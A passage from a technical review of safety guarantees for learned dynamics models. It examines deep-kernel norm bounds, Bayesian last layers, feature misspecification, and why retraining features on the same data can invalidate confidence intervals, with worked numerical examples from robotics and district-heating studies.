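They then used the intervals to certify safety. A barrier function gives every state a non-negative number, which is at most η at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most q per step under any dynamics the intervals allow, the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + Nq).

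| Intervals used, all with deep kernels | Pendulum, one step | 4D linear system, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic bound at 95 per cent | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Deterministic bound | 0.923 | 0.827 |
| Older deterministic bound | 0.499 | 0.749 |

These are lower limits on the probability of staying safe for a single step, and they fall quickly over longer runs. With the deterministic bound, q is 0.077 for the pendulum, so the certified probability over ten steps is 0.23. With the probabilistic bound, it is still 0.999.

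The proof of that result has a weak point. A certificate requires all the intervals to be correct at once, but the probabilistic bound holds for one input at a time. Reed and colleagues extend the bound to a region by taking the widest interval in it, but this does not give the probability that all the intervals are correct together. A union bound over 1,600 inputs would fix this for those inputs, but it would make the noise term 1.7 times as large. The deterministic certificates do not have this problem, though like the probabilistic ones they require a correct B.

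### Can the deep kernel keep the old norm bound?

Reed and colleagues used the squared exponential kernel to calculate a norm bound for each system, increased the bound to be cautious, and applied the same number to the deep kernel. They argue that a deep kernel can reduce σ without increasing B, and this makes their intervals so tight.

Their reasoning rests on a formula from Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*:

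‖f‖ ≤ (largest |f(x)|) / √(smallest k(x, x′))

A deep kernel tends to relate distant inputs more strongly, so its smallest value is larger and the formula gives a smaller number. Reed and colleagues checked this at 50,000 random test points. For the 5D car, the smallest kernel value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to between 0.06 and 0.29, depending on the output.

The near-merge example shows that the formula is wrong. The largest |f| there is 0.5, and at feature distances of 3, 1 and 0.1 the formula gives 4.74, 0.64 and 0.50, while the smallest possible norms are 0.71, 1.13 and 10.01. The norm must grow without limit as the inputs merge, but the formula's value falls. Even a correct formula would only let us compare two upper limits, and a smaller upper limit does not show that the norm is smaller.

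The mistake is in one step of the proof. A number C is an upper bound on the norm if C²k(x, x′) − f(x)f(x′) is a kernel, which means that its matrix on any set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. Jackson and colleagues only ensure that the entries of this matrix are not negative. For two inputs 0.1 apart, their choice of C gives a matrix with 0.001 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. All the entries are positive, but one eigenvalue is about −0.5.

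With a plain kernel on a wide domain, the mistake may do little damage. If the smallest kernel value is 10⁻¹⁵, the formula gives a norm bound more than ten million times the largest |f|, and few functions of interest have a norm that large. With the deep kernel for the 5D car, the bound is only about two to four times the largest |f|. The deep kernel therefore lacks the plain kernel's accidental safety margin, although merging makes a margin necessary.

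A more general argument does not depend on this formula. Suppose the user knows only that f has norm at most B under the plain kernel. A bound B′ for the deep kernel is then justified only if every function with norm at most B under the plain kernel has norm at most B′ under the deep kernel. Kanagawa and colleagues showed that, with noise-free data, Bσ(x) is the largest possible error at x for functions with norm at most B. A justified bound B′ therefore allows every function that the plain kernel's bound allows, so B′ times the deep kernel's σ can't be smaller than B times the plain kernel's σ.

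At least without noise, a norm bound carried over from the plain kernel cannot justify a tighter interval. If σ shrinks while B stays the same, the new model excludes some functions that the old one allowed. Excluding them may be right, but justifying it requires further knowledge about f.

On a finite set of candidate inputs, we can compute a valid B′ if no two inputs have exactly the same features. Let K be the plain kernel's matrix on those inputs and K_φ the deep kernel's. Zhang and Zhao's results imply that B′ = CB is valid if C²K_φ − K has no negative eigenvalues. If a and b are 1 apart as raw inputs and 0.1 apart as features, the smallest such C is 8.9. Multiplying it by the minimum norm under the plain kernel, 1.13, gives 10, which is the true minimum under the deep kernel.

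If both kernels have k(x, x) = 1, C equals 1 only when the kernels are identical. The difference K_φ − K has zeros on its diagonal, so it has a negative eigenvalue unless all its entries are zero. Any feature map that changes a kernel value therefore increases the norm of some function.

On a continuous range of inputs, there may be no finite C. Ikeda and colleagues prove that, for a class of kernels that includes the squared exponential, only affine maps (a linear map plus a shift) carry every function in the RKHS to another function in it. Applying this result to the inverse of φ shows that any non-linear, invertible feature map with as many outputs as inputs pushes some functions out of the space. If φ simply multiplies all distances by 2, the norm grows by a factor of at most 2^(d/2), which is 5.7 for d = 5. But if φ shrinks all distances, there is no finite bound on how much the norm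 can grow.

The old B can still be valid for the particular f of interest if φ keeps apart the inputs where f differs and does not force g to be more irregular than f was. Reed and colleagues train their network to predict f, which helps. If the network's error is at most e everywhere and its prediction is one of the features, two inputs whose true values differ by 1 have features at least 1 − 2e apart. For those features to be only 0.1 apart, the error would have to be at least 0.45 somewhere. But this argument assumes an error limit that holds at every input, measured or not, which is what the confidence bound was supposed to provide.

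Even a network that learns f perfectly does not quite satisfy the membership premise. If φ(x) = f(x), then g(z) = z, and the squared exponential kernel's RKHS does not contain this function on an interval. Functions in that RKHS are analytic, so one that equalled z on the interval would equal z everywhere, which is impossible because they are also bounded. The same argument excludes the linear test function in two dimensions under the plain kernel. Functions with a finite norm can follow a line closely over a limited range, so the practical effect may be small. Adding a linear kernel zz′ to k₀ removes this particular problem, because g(z) = z then has a norm of at most 1.

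### Estimating the norm under a learned kernel

In the bounded-noise theorem, c is a lower limit on the squared norm of f, so B is too small if c exceeds B². Suppose the features of a and b are 0.1 apart, the readings are 0.5 and −0.5, R is 0.1 and √λ is 0.02. Then c is 59, and any B below 7.7 is too small. This check needs readings at both a and b. A dataset collected in advance may well contain both, but a safe-exploration algorithm would have to measure b, the unsafe input it is supposed to avoid, before it could detect the error.

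Tokmak and colleagues' method estimates B from the norms of random RKHS functions. It applies to a fixed kernel, so one could try it with a frozen network. But every function in the deep kernel's RKHS has the same value at inputs that the network maps to the same features, so one cannot tell from these functions' norms that the true function f is outside the space. The method's assumption about the norm of f also fails if f has no finite norm. Even with an ordinary kernel, an underestimated norm can lead to an unsafe experiment, as Tokmak and colleagues show in a one-dimensional example.

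A norm bound is easier to maintain when the choice of learned kernel is more restricted. *Meta-Learning Hypothesis Spaces for Sequential Decision-making* (2022) learns a kernel from offline data as a combination of known base kernels, and proves that the resulting confidence sets are valid under its conditions. A function's norm under a weighted sum of kernels is at most its norm under any one of those kernels divided by the square root of that kernel's weight. If the right base kernel has a weight of 0.25, the norm at most doubles. A network that can move two inputs arbitrarily close together has no such limit on the norm.

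It is unclear whether anyone has derived a comparable limit for trained neural features. *New norm estimate for composition operators* (2025) studies how composing functions with a map changes their norms, but its examples are spaces of complex analytic functions. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (2026) takes the kernel as given and assumes that the norm of f is at most B, so the user has to supply B.

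## Bayesian last layers and the assumption that the features are right

A Bayesian last layer is a linear model on frozen features, with perhaps a few dozen unknown output weights. Its confidence bound holds at any network width. The norm bound B becomes a limit on the size of the weights, and data from similar systems can help set that limit. However, the confidence bound assumes that the unknown function is an exact weighted sum of the features.

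### The linear model and its bound

The model for a measurement at input x is

y = θᵀφ(x) + noise

where φ(x) is the frozen network's list of d features and θ is the list of d unknown weights. The user starts with a guess θ̄₀ and a precision matrix Λ₀, which expresses how certain the guess is in each direction. A measurement y_t with features φ_t updates both:

Λ_t = Λ_{t−1} + φ_t φ_tᵀ

θ̄_t = θ̄_{t−1} + Λ_t⁻¹ φ_t (y_t − θ̄_{t−1}ᵀφ_t)

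The weights move in proportion to the prediction error, but move less in directions that earlier measurements have covered. The prediction at x is θ̄_tᵀφ(x), with standard deviation σ_t(x) = σ√(φ(x)ᵀΛ_t⁻¹φ(x)), where σ without a subscript is the size of the noise, written as R in earlier formulas. Λ_t has d rows however many measurements there are, so each update takes the same amount of computation throughout a run.

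Suppose there are two features, Λ₀ is the identity matrix and θ̄₀ is zero. One measurement of 1 at features (1, 0) changes the weights to (0.5, 0). The standard deviation at those features falls from σ to 0.71σ, while at (0, 1) it stays at σ.

*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* gives the confidence bound in a compact form. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs and all rounds at once, the true value θ*ᵀφ(x) lies within β_t σ_t(x) of the prediction, where

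β_t = √(2 ln(det(Λ_t)^½ / (δ det(Λ₀)^½))) + √(C/σ²).

The user supplies C, an upper limit on (θ* − θ̄₀)ᵀΛ₀(θ* − θ̄₀). This expression is the squared distance between the true weights θ* and the starting guess θ̄₀, with each direction weighted by its precision. If Λ₀ is the identity and θ̄₀ is zero, C = 4 means θ* has length at most 2. In general, √C is the norm bound B for the kernel φ(x)ᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ(x′), and with λ = 1 the interval is identical to the one Fiedler and colleagues recovered for kernels.

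The first part of β covers the noise and comes from the "self-normalised" bound in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011). Noise shifts the estimated weights by Λ_t⁻¹S_t, where S_t is the sum of all past feature vectors, each multiplied by its noise term. For any fixed vector v, exp(vᵀS_t/σ − ½vᵀ(Λ_t − Λ₀)v) has an expected value of at most 1. Averaging it over normally distributed v gives a closed formula that contains the two determinants. This average is positive and also has an expected value of at most 1, so it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Applying the same argument at the first round where the bound fails extends the guarantee to all rounds together. As in other bounds that allow adaptive choices, each feature vector must be fixed before its noise term is drawn.

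The noise part of β stays moderate when there are few features. Suppose there are 32 features with a combined length of at most 1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 measurements, the noise part is at most 18, compared with 89 for the NTK in ten dimensions under the same noise settings.

The membership premise, however, becomes much stricter. On a set of 1,000 inputs, the squared exponential kernel can represent any list of 1,000 values. Thirty-two features can represent only a 32-dimensional subspace of those lists, and there is no reason to expect a safety function to lie in that subspace unless the training of the features ensured it.

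### Features trained on many similar robots

In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) train the features on many related systems before the robot starts work. They consider robots whose dynamics are partly unknown, such as one that has just picked up a payload of unknown mass. The next state is the sum of a known function of the current state and action, an unknown function g, and bounded noise. The unknown properties are drawn at random for each episode and stay fixed throughout it.

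They collect trajectories offline from many systems with different properties. Training adjusts the features, θ̄₀ and Λ₀ together so that, once the model has updated its last layer on the earlier part of a trajectory, it predicts each next state well. This is a form of meta-learning. On the robot, only the last-layer weights change, and each dimension of the state has its own set.

The safety proof rests on three assumptions:

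- Safe start: the robot begins in a set of states where a known controller can keep it indefinitely, whatever the payload and the noise. This has the role of SafeOpt's seed set.
- Capacity: for every possible system, some weights reproduce g exactly, at every state and every action.
- Calibration: for a newly drawn system, the true weights lie within the prior's own confidence region with at least the stated probability.

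The calibration assumption replaces C/σ² with a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. With 32 features, six state dimensions and δ = 0.1, this quantile is about 54. If Λ₀ is a multiple of the identity, β starts at about 10.5, of which 7.4 comes from the quantile. Lew and colleagues used this theoretical multiplier in their experiments.

This is a more convincing source for a norm bound than an engineer's guess, because it can be tested on other systems. The calibration assumption has to hold with probability 0.992 in each dimension here. About 360 held-out systems without a single failure would support that at 95 per cent confidence, which is practical in a simulator. But the test would not show whether the assumption holds for a payload outside the range used in training.

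Lew and colleagues propose checking both training assumptions by evaluating the model's predictions on a validation dataset, and rescaling the prior if it is too narrow. This is a reasonable test of calibration but a weak test of capacity, because a validation set measures errors only at sampled states, often as an average, while the capacity assumption requires zero error everywhere.

### From confidence sets to safe trajectories

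Many methods in this field require each constraint to hold with probability 1 − δ at each time step. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the whole run is safe with probability only 0.37. Lew and colleagues instead impose a joint chance constraint, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot avoids all obstacles and respects all limits at every step, and finishes in the goal region.

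The planner meets this constraint by considering every weight vector in the current confidence set. For each step of a planned sequence of actions, it computes the reachable set, which contains all states the robot could be in under some such weights and some allowed noise. The plan is acceptable if these sets avoid every obstacle. When no acceptable plan leads to the goal, the robot makes an exploratory movement that gathers as much information as possible about its dynamics and ends back in the safe starting set. The theorem guarantees safety however long this exploration takes, even if the goal is unreachable.

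The software only approximates the reachable sets. It samples up to 2,500 combinations of weights and noise, simulates each one and takes the convex hull of the results, so it can miss extreme states. The method's guarantee holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

The main simulation modeled a free-flying space robot whose payload brought its total mass to between 25 and 60 kg. For each setting, Lew and colleagues ran 250 random problems. A run counted as a success if the robot met every constraint and reached the goal.

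| Method | Success, low noise | Success, high noise | No collision, high noise | Exploratory movements, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features, δ = 0.1 | 93.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% | 2.4 |
| Learned features, δ = 0.2 | 93.6% | 89.6% | 91.6% | 2.3 |
| Learned features, δ = 0.5 | 93.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% | 2.0 |
| Learned features, mean weights only | 19.6% | 37.2% | 58.8% | 0 |
| Random features, δ = 0.1 | 59.6% | 54.4% | 84.0% | 1.0 |

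Ignoring the uncertainty in the weights was disastrous, but the results do not clearly confirm the guarantee. At δ = 0.1 and high noise, the success rate was 90.0 per cent with a margin of 3.7 points, so the true rate may be slightly below the guaranteed 90. At low noise, about 7 per cent of runs failed whatever the value of δ, which suggests that the confidence sets did not cause these failures. Lew and colleagues suspect that the sampled reachable sets caused them. If so, choosing δ = 0.01 would probably not have reduced failures to 1 per cent.

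The last row tests wrong features directly by replacing the 32 learned features with 128 random Fourier features, which approximate a standard kernel. With these features, the robot explored only once on average before it set off for the goal, and it collided in 16 per cent of runs. Its confidence sets shrank after the first movement even though its features could not represent the dynamics. Lew and colleagues calibrated the prior for these features too, and attribute the poor results to substantial violations of the capacity assumption.

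In the hardware tests, a robot of about 16 kg floated on air bearings over a granite table. It first drifted with almost no thrust to estimate the table's tilt, then made two stronger movements to estimate its inertia, and then reached the goal without violating a constraint. A version that used only the mean weights hit obstacles. Some other runs never reached the goal because the gas tanks ran empty, trajectory optimisation failed, or the weights adapted wrongly to noise and to differences between simulation and reality. In these cases the robot kept exploring inside its safe starting set. There were too few tests to measure a failure rate.

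### A district heating network

*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* builds on this work. Its model is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one time step to the next and uses that state as the feature vector. The controller plans several steps ahead, applies the start of the plan and replans. It accepts a hidden state only if the whole confidence interval of the output lies within the operating limits.

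To decide when to stop exploring, the controller compares two costs. The pessimistic cost assumes that the plan must be safe for the entire interval, while the optimistic cost allows the most favourable weights. Exploration ends once the difference falls below a threshold, because learning more could then save little. The paper proves four properties that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

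- every planning problem has a solution;
- the true system always stays within its limits;
- each exploration phase ends after a finite number of iterations;
- after exploration, the cost is within the threshold of what a controller with the true weights could achieve under slightly tighter limits.

The test simulated one day of a district heating network, in which a central station supplies hot water to five consumers. The controller sets the supply temperature and must keep the station's power and the temperature at the farthest consumer within limits. The neural network has six hidden states and was trained on ten days of data.

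With a constant supply temperature, heat production cost €7,458.89 for the day. A controller that knew the true output weights reduced this to €7,199.90. The learning controller reduced it to €7,207.62, achieving 97 per cent of the possible saving. It stopped exploring at about 4 a.m. and broke no limit, although the minimum temperature required at the farthest consumer rose from 60°C to 70°C during the day.

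The theorem assumes that the pre-trained network's state dynamics are exactly right and that the controller can read the hidden state. All the uncertainty is then in the output layer, so the theorem needs no reachable sets. The experiment made the dynamics exactly right by construction, since the learning controller received the all-knowing model's hidden layers and had to recover only its output weights. The controller also started from 0.3 times the true weights θ*, with Λ₀ equal to 0.3 times the identity. The smallest valid C was therefore 0.147 times the squared length of θ*, which only someone who already knows θ* can calculate. The results support the algorithm but provide no evidence about a real heating network whose hidden dynamics differ from the model's.

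### When the features are slightly wrong

Suppose the best weights θ* leave a remainder: f(x) = θ*ᵀφ(x) + Δ(x), where |Δ(x)| is at most ε at every input. This ε is the misspecification. Each reading then contains Δ at the measured input as well as noise, and the regression cannot distinguish the two. The update formulas give the resulting extra shift in the prediction at x:

φ(x)ᵀΛ_t⁻¹ Σ_s Δ(x_s)φ_s

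In size, this is at most ε Σ_s |φ(x)ᵀΛ_t⁻¹φ_s|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of t absolute values is at most √t times the square root of the sum of their squares. The sum of squares is φ(x)ᵀΛ_t⁻¹(Λ_t − Λ₀)Λ_t⁻¹φ(x), which is at most φ(x)ᵀΛ_t⁻¹φ(x). Let ‖φ(x)‖ stand for the square root of this last expression, the length of φ(x) in the Λ_t⁻¹ norm. Adding the remainder at x itself, the error grows by at most

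ε(1 + √t ‖φ(x)‖).

Lew and colleagues derive the same √t term in an appendix but leave the size of ε and the extension of their safety theorem to later work.

If the measurements cover all d feature directions evenly and the features have length 1, ‖φ(x)‖ is about √(d/t), and the extra error approaches ε(1 + √d). More data do not reduce this error. The table shows this for d = 32, ε = 0.05, σ = 0.1, C = 4, δ = 0.05 and Λ₀ equal to the identity.

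| Measurements | Half-width of the reported interval | Extra error from misspecification, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Early on, the interval is probably wide enough to cover the extra error. After 10,000 measurements, it is too narrow to do so in the worst case. The worst case requires Δ to line up with the features in an unfavourable pattern, and a remainder that changes irregularly from input to input would largely average out. But training a network does not ensure that its remainder is irregular.

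Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, studied how far a learner can reduce this error by choosing its measurements well. They prove that any feature map has a small set of inputs, about 175 for 32 features, from which least squares without noise estimates every value to within ε(1 + √(2d)). With noise, they bound the regret over n rounds by a term of order √n plus one of order εn√d, up to logarithms. The second term amounts to a loss of about ε√d per round, however long the learner runs.

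For some feature maps, no method does much better. Lattimore and colleagues construct features that are almost at right angles, and a reward that is 1 for a single action and 0 for all others. A linear model fits this reward to within ε, yet the learner can find the good action only by trying actions one after another. With 1,000 features, coming within 2ε of the best reward can take more than 10¹³ trials. With 32 features, the same lower bound is only one or two trials, so it does not rule out better results for small last layers. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) describes the same trade-off for reinforcement learning. Finding a policy within about ε of the best can take exponentially many trials, but a learner with a simulator can get within about ε√d in a polynomial number.

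Lattimore and colleagues note that if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no √d factor on ε. A network can therefore pass a validation test with an average error close to ε and still have errors several times larger at particular inputs.

A safe learner cannot use the well-chosen set of inputs either, because some of them may be unsafe. It measures near its seed and extrapolates, which makes √t‖φ(x)‖ much larger than √d. Suppose the features are (1, z), where z is a control setting, and the true safety margin is 0.15 at z = 0, 0.20 at z = 0.1 and −0.3 at z = 1. The line 0.2 − 0.5z is within 0.05 of all three values. The learner takes 5,000 readings at z = 0 and another 5,000 at z = 0.1, with σ, C, δ and Λ₀ as in the table.

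The readings rise slightly with z, so the fitted line slopes upwards. Apart from a negligible effect of noise, the prediction at z = 1 is 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.019. With β = 24.3, the lower limit is 0.18, so the safety rule certifies a setting whose true margin is −0.3. The misspecification bound for ε = 0.05 lowers the limit by 0.98, to −0.80, which prevents the mistake.

A user who knows ε can therefore restore the guarantee by widening the interval, but this makes the learner considerably more cautious. Otherwise, the user must assume a value for ε as well as for C, and that value has to hold at inputs the learner has not yet judged safe to measure.

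### Retraining the features

An obvious remedy for wrong features is to keep training them as data arrive. Neural-LinUCB, the algorithm in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, does this for bandits. It scores actions as NeuralUCB does, but computes uncertainty from the last layer alone. It updates the output weights as above and, every H rounds (100 in the experiments), retrains the hidden layers from their initial values.

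The learner does not recompute the precision matrix after retraining the network, so the matrix still contains the features that the network produced at the time of each measurement. This can make the standard deviations wrong if the features change much. Suppose an action had features (1, 0) when the learner tried it 100 times, and retraining then gives these features to an action that the learner has never tried. With Λ₀ equal to the identity, the untried action now has a standard deviation of about 0.1σ, as if the learner had measured it 100 times.

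The regret bound has an extra term to account for changing features. The first term is of order √T, where T is the number of rounds, as for a linear bandit with known features. The extra term is of order m^(−1/6)·T, where m is the network's width. It grows linearly with T, like the misspecification term of Lattimore and colleagues, with m^(−1/6) in place of ε.

The condition m ≥ T³ is needed to bring this second part down to order √T. For 1,000 rounds, it requires a billion units in a hidden layer. The experiments used a width of 2,000 for 15,000 rounds, which would require more than 3 × 10¹² units. At the actual width, m^(−1/6)·T is about 4,200, while √T is about 122. The reduction to √T also assumes that a measure of the distance between the network's outputs and the true rewards stays constant as T grows, so the quality of the learned features is partly assumed here too.

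The theorem also prescribes a step size for the retraining. For the experiment on one of the datasets, it would be below 10⁻³³ if the unknown constant were 1, but the experiment used 10⁻⁵. Steps as small as the theorem requires hardly move the hidden weights, so the proof covers retraining only when it leaves the features almost unchanged, which is lazy training again.

On three classification datasets turned into bandit problems, the algorithm had lower regret than NeuralUCB, and on one of them it finished in 783 seconds, compared with 19,028 for NeuralUCB. But it used a constant multiplier of 0.02, far below the value in the theorem, so its low regret is not evidence that its intervals were valid.

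Later work has extended the approach without relaxing the width condition. Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, apply it to problems where the learner sees only which of two actions someone prefers. They need a width of order T⁶ because the output weights no longer have an exact formula. An earlier method that explores with all the network's parameters needed T¹⁴. In their comparison, T³ is still the lowest requirement for any neural bandit. Freezing the features removes the width condition, but ε then stays as large as it was after the original training.

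## Why the features must be fixed before the data they are judged on

Retraining a network on new measurements could reduce the errors in its features, but the same measurements would then be used both to learn the features and to decide how far to trust them. The confidence bound can then fail, whatever the network's width, because its proof assumes that the features don't depend on the noise in those measurements.

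### The step in the proof

The step concerns the noise sum from the last-layer bound,

S_t = Σ_s ε_s φ(x_s),

which also appears in the proof for kernels, where the feature vectors may be infinitely long. Consider the moment just before reading t arrives. If φ is fixed and the algorithm has already picked x_t, then φ(x_t) is a known vector. The noise ε_t still has mean zero, so the next term of the sum does too. A sum whose next term always has mean zero given the past is a martingale. Its terms tend to cancel, so it typically grows like √t and not like t.

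Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues need this property for the exponential whose expected value must be at most 1. For a fixed vector v, it is a product with one factor per reading:

exp(a_s ε_s/R − ½a_s²), where a_s = vᵀφ(x_s).

If a_s is a known number, sub-Gaussian noise ensures that each factor has an expected value of at most 1, and that the product does too. If the features depend on ε_s, so does a_s, and the inequality can fail. For example, suppose ε_s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, R = 1 and a_s = ε_s. Every factor is then exp(½) ≈ 1.65, and the product after 100 readings is about 5 × 10²¹.

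*Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (2023) states the condition directly for features, requiring that the history up to round t − 1 determine φ(a_t), where a_t is the action in round t. A network retrained on all earlier readings satisfies this if the algorithm stores each feature vector as computed at the time of measurement, before the new noise arrives. Neural-LinUCB does this. But a single set of output weights must then reproduce the true function with the features from every past version of the network, which is rarely possible. If the algorithm instead recomputes the old features with the new network, each φ(x_s) depends on its own noise term and the sum is no longer a martingale.

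Flynn and Reeb's proof rules out retraining even more plainly. It puts a normal distribution with covariance cK_t on guesses for the readings, where c is a constant and K_t is the kernel matrix. This distribution must be fixed before the new reading arrives, and its marginal distribution over the earlier readings must be the same as in the previous round. Retraining changes the kernel values between old inputs, so it violates the second condition even if the network is trained only on past data.

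Newer bounds still need a given kernel. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) derives from Flynn and Reeb's result the multiplier

β = √(B² + (2R²/λ)(γ_t + ln(1/δ))).

In the earlier example with B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and one measurement, this reduces β from 5.26 to 3.82. The algorithm may use earlier readings to choose its inputs, but not to choose its kernel.

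### A feature that copies the noise

In the following example, only this premise fails. The true function is 0 everywhere. An algorithm takes 100 readings, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so they are pure noise with variance 1 and R = 1. A network with a single feature then trains on them until φ(x_s) equals the reading at every measured input. The zero function belongs to every RKHS and has norm 0, so B = 0 is a valid norm bound. The formula gives the multiplier, with λ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

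Regression on this feature gives it a weight of 100/101, or 0.99. At a new input with a feature value of 1, the prediction is 0.99, σ is 1/√101 = 0.10 and β is 3.26. The interval extends 0.32 to either side of the prediction, but the error is 0.99. With a safety threshold of 0.5, the rule would certify this input because the interval's lower limit is 0.67.

For a fixed feature with values of ±1, the sum S_t after 100 readings has mean zero and a standard deviation of 10, and the bound allows for a sum of up to 32.7. Here the feature equals the noise at every reading, so each term is ε_s² = 1 and the sum is 100. More data make the problem worse, since after 10,000 readings the interval extends only 0.04 to either side, while the error has risen to almost exactly 1.

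Choosing the feature by marginal likelihood would not prevent this. Ignoring constants, the log marginal likelihood is −2.8 for the feature that copies the noise and −50 for the correct model, a feature that is always zero.

The interval can fail too often even if the network doesn't copy the noise exactly. Suppose the user generates 1,000 random features with values of ±1 and keeps the one that fits the 100 readings best. For any single feature, the noise sum exceeds 32.7 with a probability of about 0.0009. For the best of 1,000, the probability is 58 per cent, although the interval is supposed to fail at most 5 per cent of the time.

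### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to train the features on one dataset and compute the interval from another. Given the first dataset, φ is a fixed function, so the theorem applies to the second dataset. Reed et al. and Lew et al. trained their features beforehand, just as Chowdhury and Gopalan fitted their sensor kernel to earlier readings.

After the split, the training data no longer help narrow the interval. Someone must also collect those data without causing harm, perhaps in a simulator or on similar systems. Splitting the data does not justify the membership and norm premises either.

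Features given by a formula need no training data. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the squared exponential kernel with finitely many trigonometric features. Its bound for safe control includes an explicit limit on the approximation error. However, features given by a formula cannot adapt to the task.

During exploration, the equivalent remedy is to freeze the network and update only the output weights or the GP's data. The bound then holds in every round, but exploration can no longer improve the features, even where new readings clearly contradict them. The kernel's length scale, the scaling of the inputs and any choice between candidate networks must also stay fixed, since changing any of these changes φ or the kernel. B does not appear in the noise sum, so Tokmak and colleagues can re-estimate it after every reading while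 the kernel stays fixed.

A compromise is to retrain in epochs. At the start of each epoch, the learner trains the network on all the data so far, then freezes it and computes new intervals using only readings taken after the freeze. With E epochs, each epoch is allowed a failure probability of δ/E, so all the intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Within an epoch, the learner may choose its inputs adaptively.

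Dividing δ widens the intervals only slightly, because β depends on its logarithm. Discarding the older readings widens them much more, since immediately after retraining the new intervals are as wide as they would be with no data. The learner can still use inputs that it certified in earlier epochs, because the intervals from those epochs remain valid. Making each epoch twice as long as the last also helps, since the final epoch then contains about half of all the readings. But every new network needs its own valid norm bound.

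A union bound avoids discarding data. Suppose each of a network's p parameters can take 2,000 values, spaced 0.001 apart between −1 and 1, so that there are 2,000^p possible networks. If each network gets an equal share of δ, the noise part of the bound holds for all of them at once. The user can then train on all the readings, round the parameters to the grid and use the resulting network. Only that network has to satisfy the membership and norm premises. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use the same method on a smaller scale, dividing δ among K actions.

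The number of networks enters β through its logarithm, so the noise part becomes

(R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2p ln 2000 + 2 ln(1/δ)).

For large p, this grows like 3.9√p when R = λ = 1. Numbers stored in 32 bits already form a grid, so rounding is optional, but skipping it raises the factor from 3.9 to 6.7.

The table compares these drawbacks for 1,000 readings in total, giving the half-width at an input where the feature is 1. The noise, λ, δ and B are the same as in the copied-noise example, and the feature values are ±1.

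| Method | Readings used for the interval | β | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature frozen before the first reading | 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| Half for training, half for the interval | 500 | 3.5 | 0.16 |
| Ten equal epochs, end of the last | 100 | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| Ten epochs of doubling length, end of the last | about 500 | 4.1 | 0.18 |
| Union bound, 10 trained parameters | 1,000 | 12.8 | 0.41 |
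| Union bound, 1,000 trained parameters | 1,000 | 123 | 3.9 |

With 1,000 parameters, reducing the half-width to 0.5 takes about 61,000 readings, far more than a typical robot experiment provides. A network with a million parameters would have a β of about 3,900. The union bound is therefore practical only for adjusting a few parameters of an otherwise frozen network. It divides δ equally among all networks on the grid. A user could instead give a larger share to networks near a pre-trained one, which would lower β if training ended nearby.

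Another option is to use a bound that does not rely on noise terms cancelling out. If every noise term is guaranteed to lie between −R and R, the deterministic interval used by Reed and colleagues holds for every kernel under which the function satisfies the norm bound, including one chosen after seeing the data. In the copied-noise example, the interval's half-width is 0.99, which equals the size of the error.

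*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) derives intervals from a limit on the total squared noise. These intervals are much tighter than a probabilistic bound when data are scarce, but they largely stop improving as similar measurements accumulate. The intervals of a probabilistic bound keep shrinking, but according to the paper, they may mislead if the noise is not conditionally independent with mean zero.

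### Proofs for kernels chosen from data

For some restricted families of kernels, a proof can allow the data to influence the choice of kernel. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) treat the length scales of a stationary kernel as unknown. They assume that the length scales follow a known prior and that the function is a sample from the corresponding GP. They then use Bayes' rule to compute lower and upper limits from the data, and the true length scales all lie within these limits with probability 1 − δ. This argument conditions on all the readings at once, so it doesn't need a martingale.

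Their interval uses the standard deviation for the shortest plausible length scales. A lemma shows that no other length scales within the limits give a standard deviation more than G times as large, where G² is the product over all dimensions of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit. If the ratio is 2 in each of 13 dimensions, G is about 91. The multiplier also contains 2‖y‖/σ_n, where ‖y‖ is the Euclidean norm of the vector of readings and σ_n is the noise level. For 100 readings of typical size 1 and σ_n = 0.1, this term alone is 200.

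Capone and colleagues call multipliers of this size impractical and set the squared multiplier to 2 in their experiments. With that setting, a correct normal model would have about 16 per cent of values outside its intervals. On data from a Sarcos robot arm with 21 input dimensions and 5,000 training points, 2 per cent of test values fell outside their method's intervals, compared with 98 per cent for an ordinary GP. On Boston house prices with 450 training points, the figures were 35 and 48 per cent. The shorter length scales helped considerably, but these experiments do not test the theorem's guarantee.

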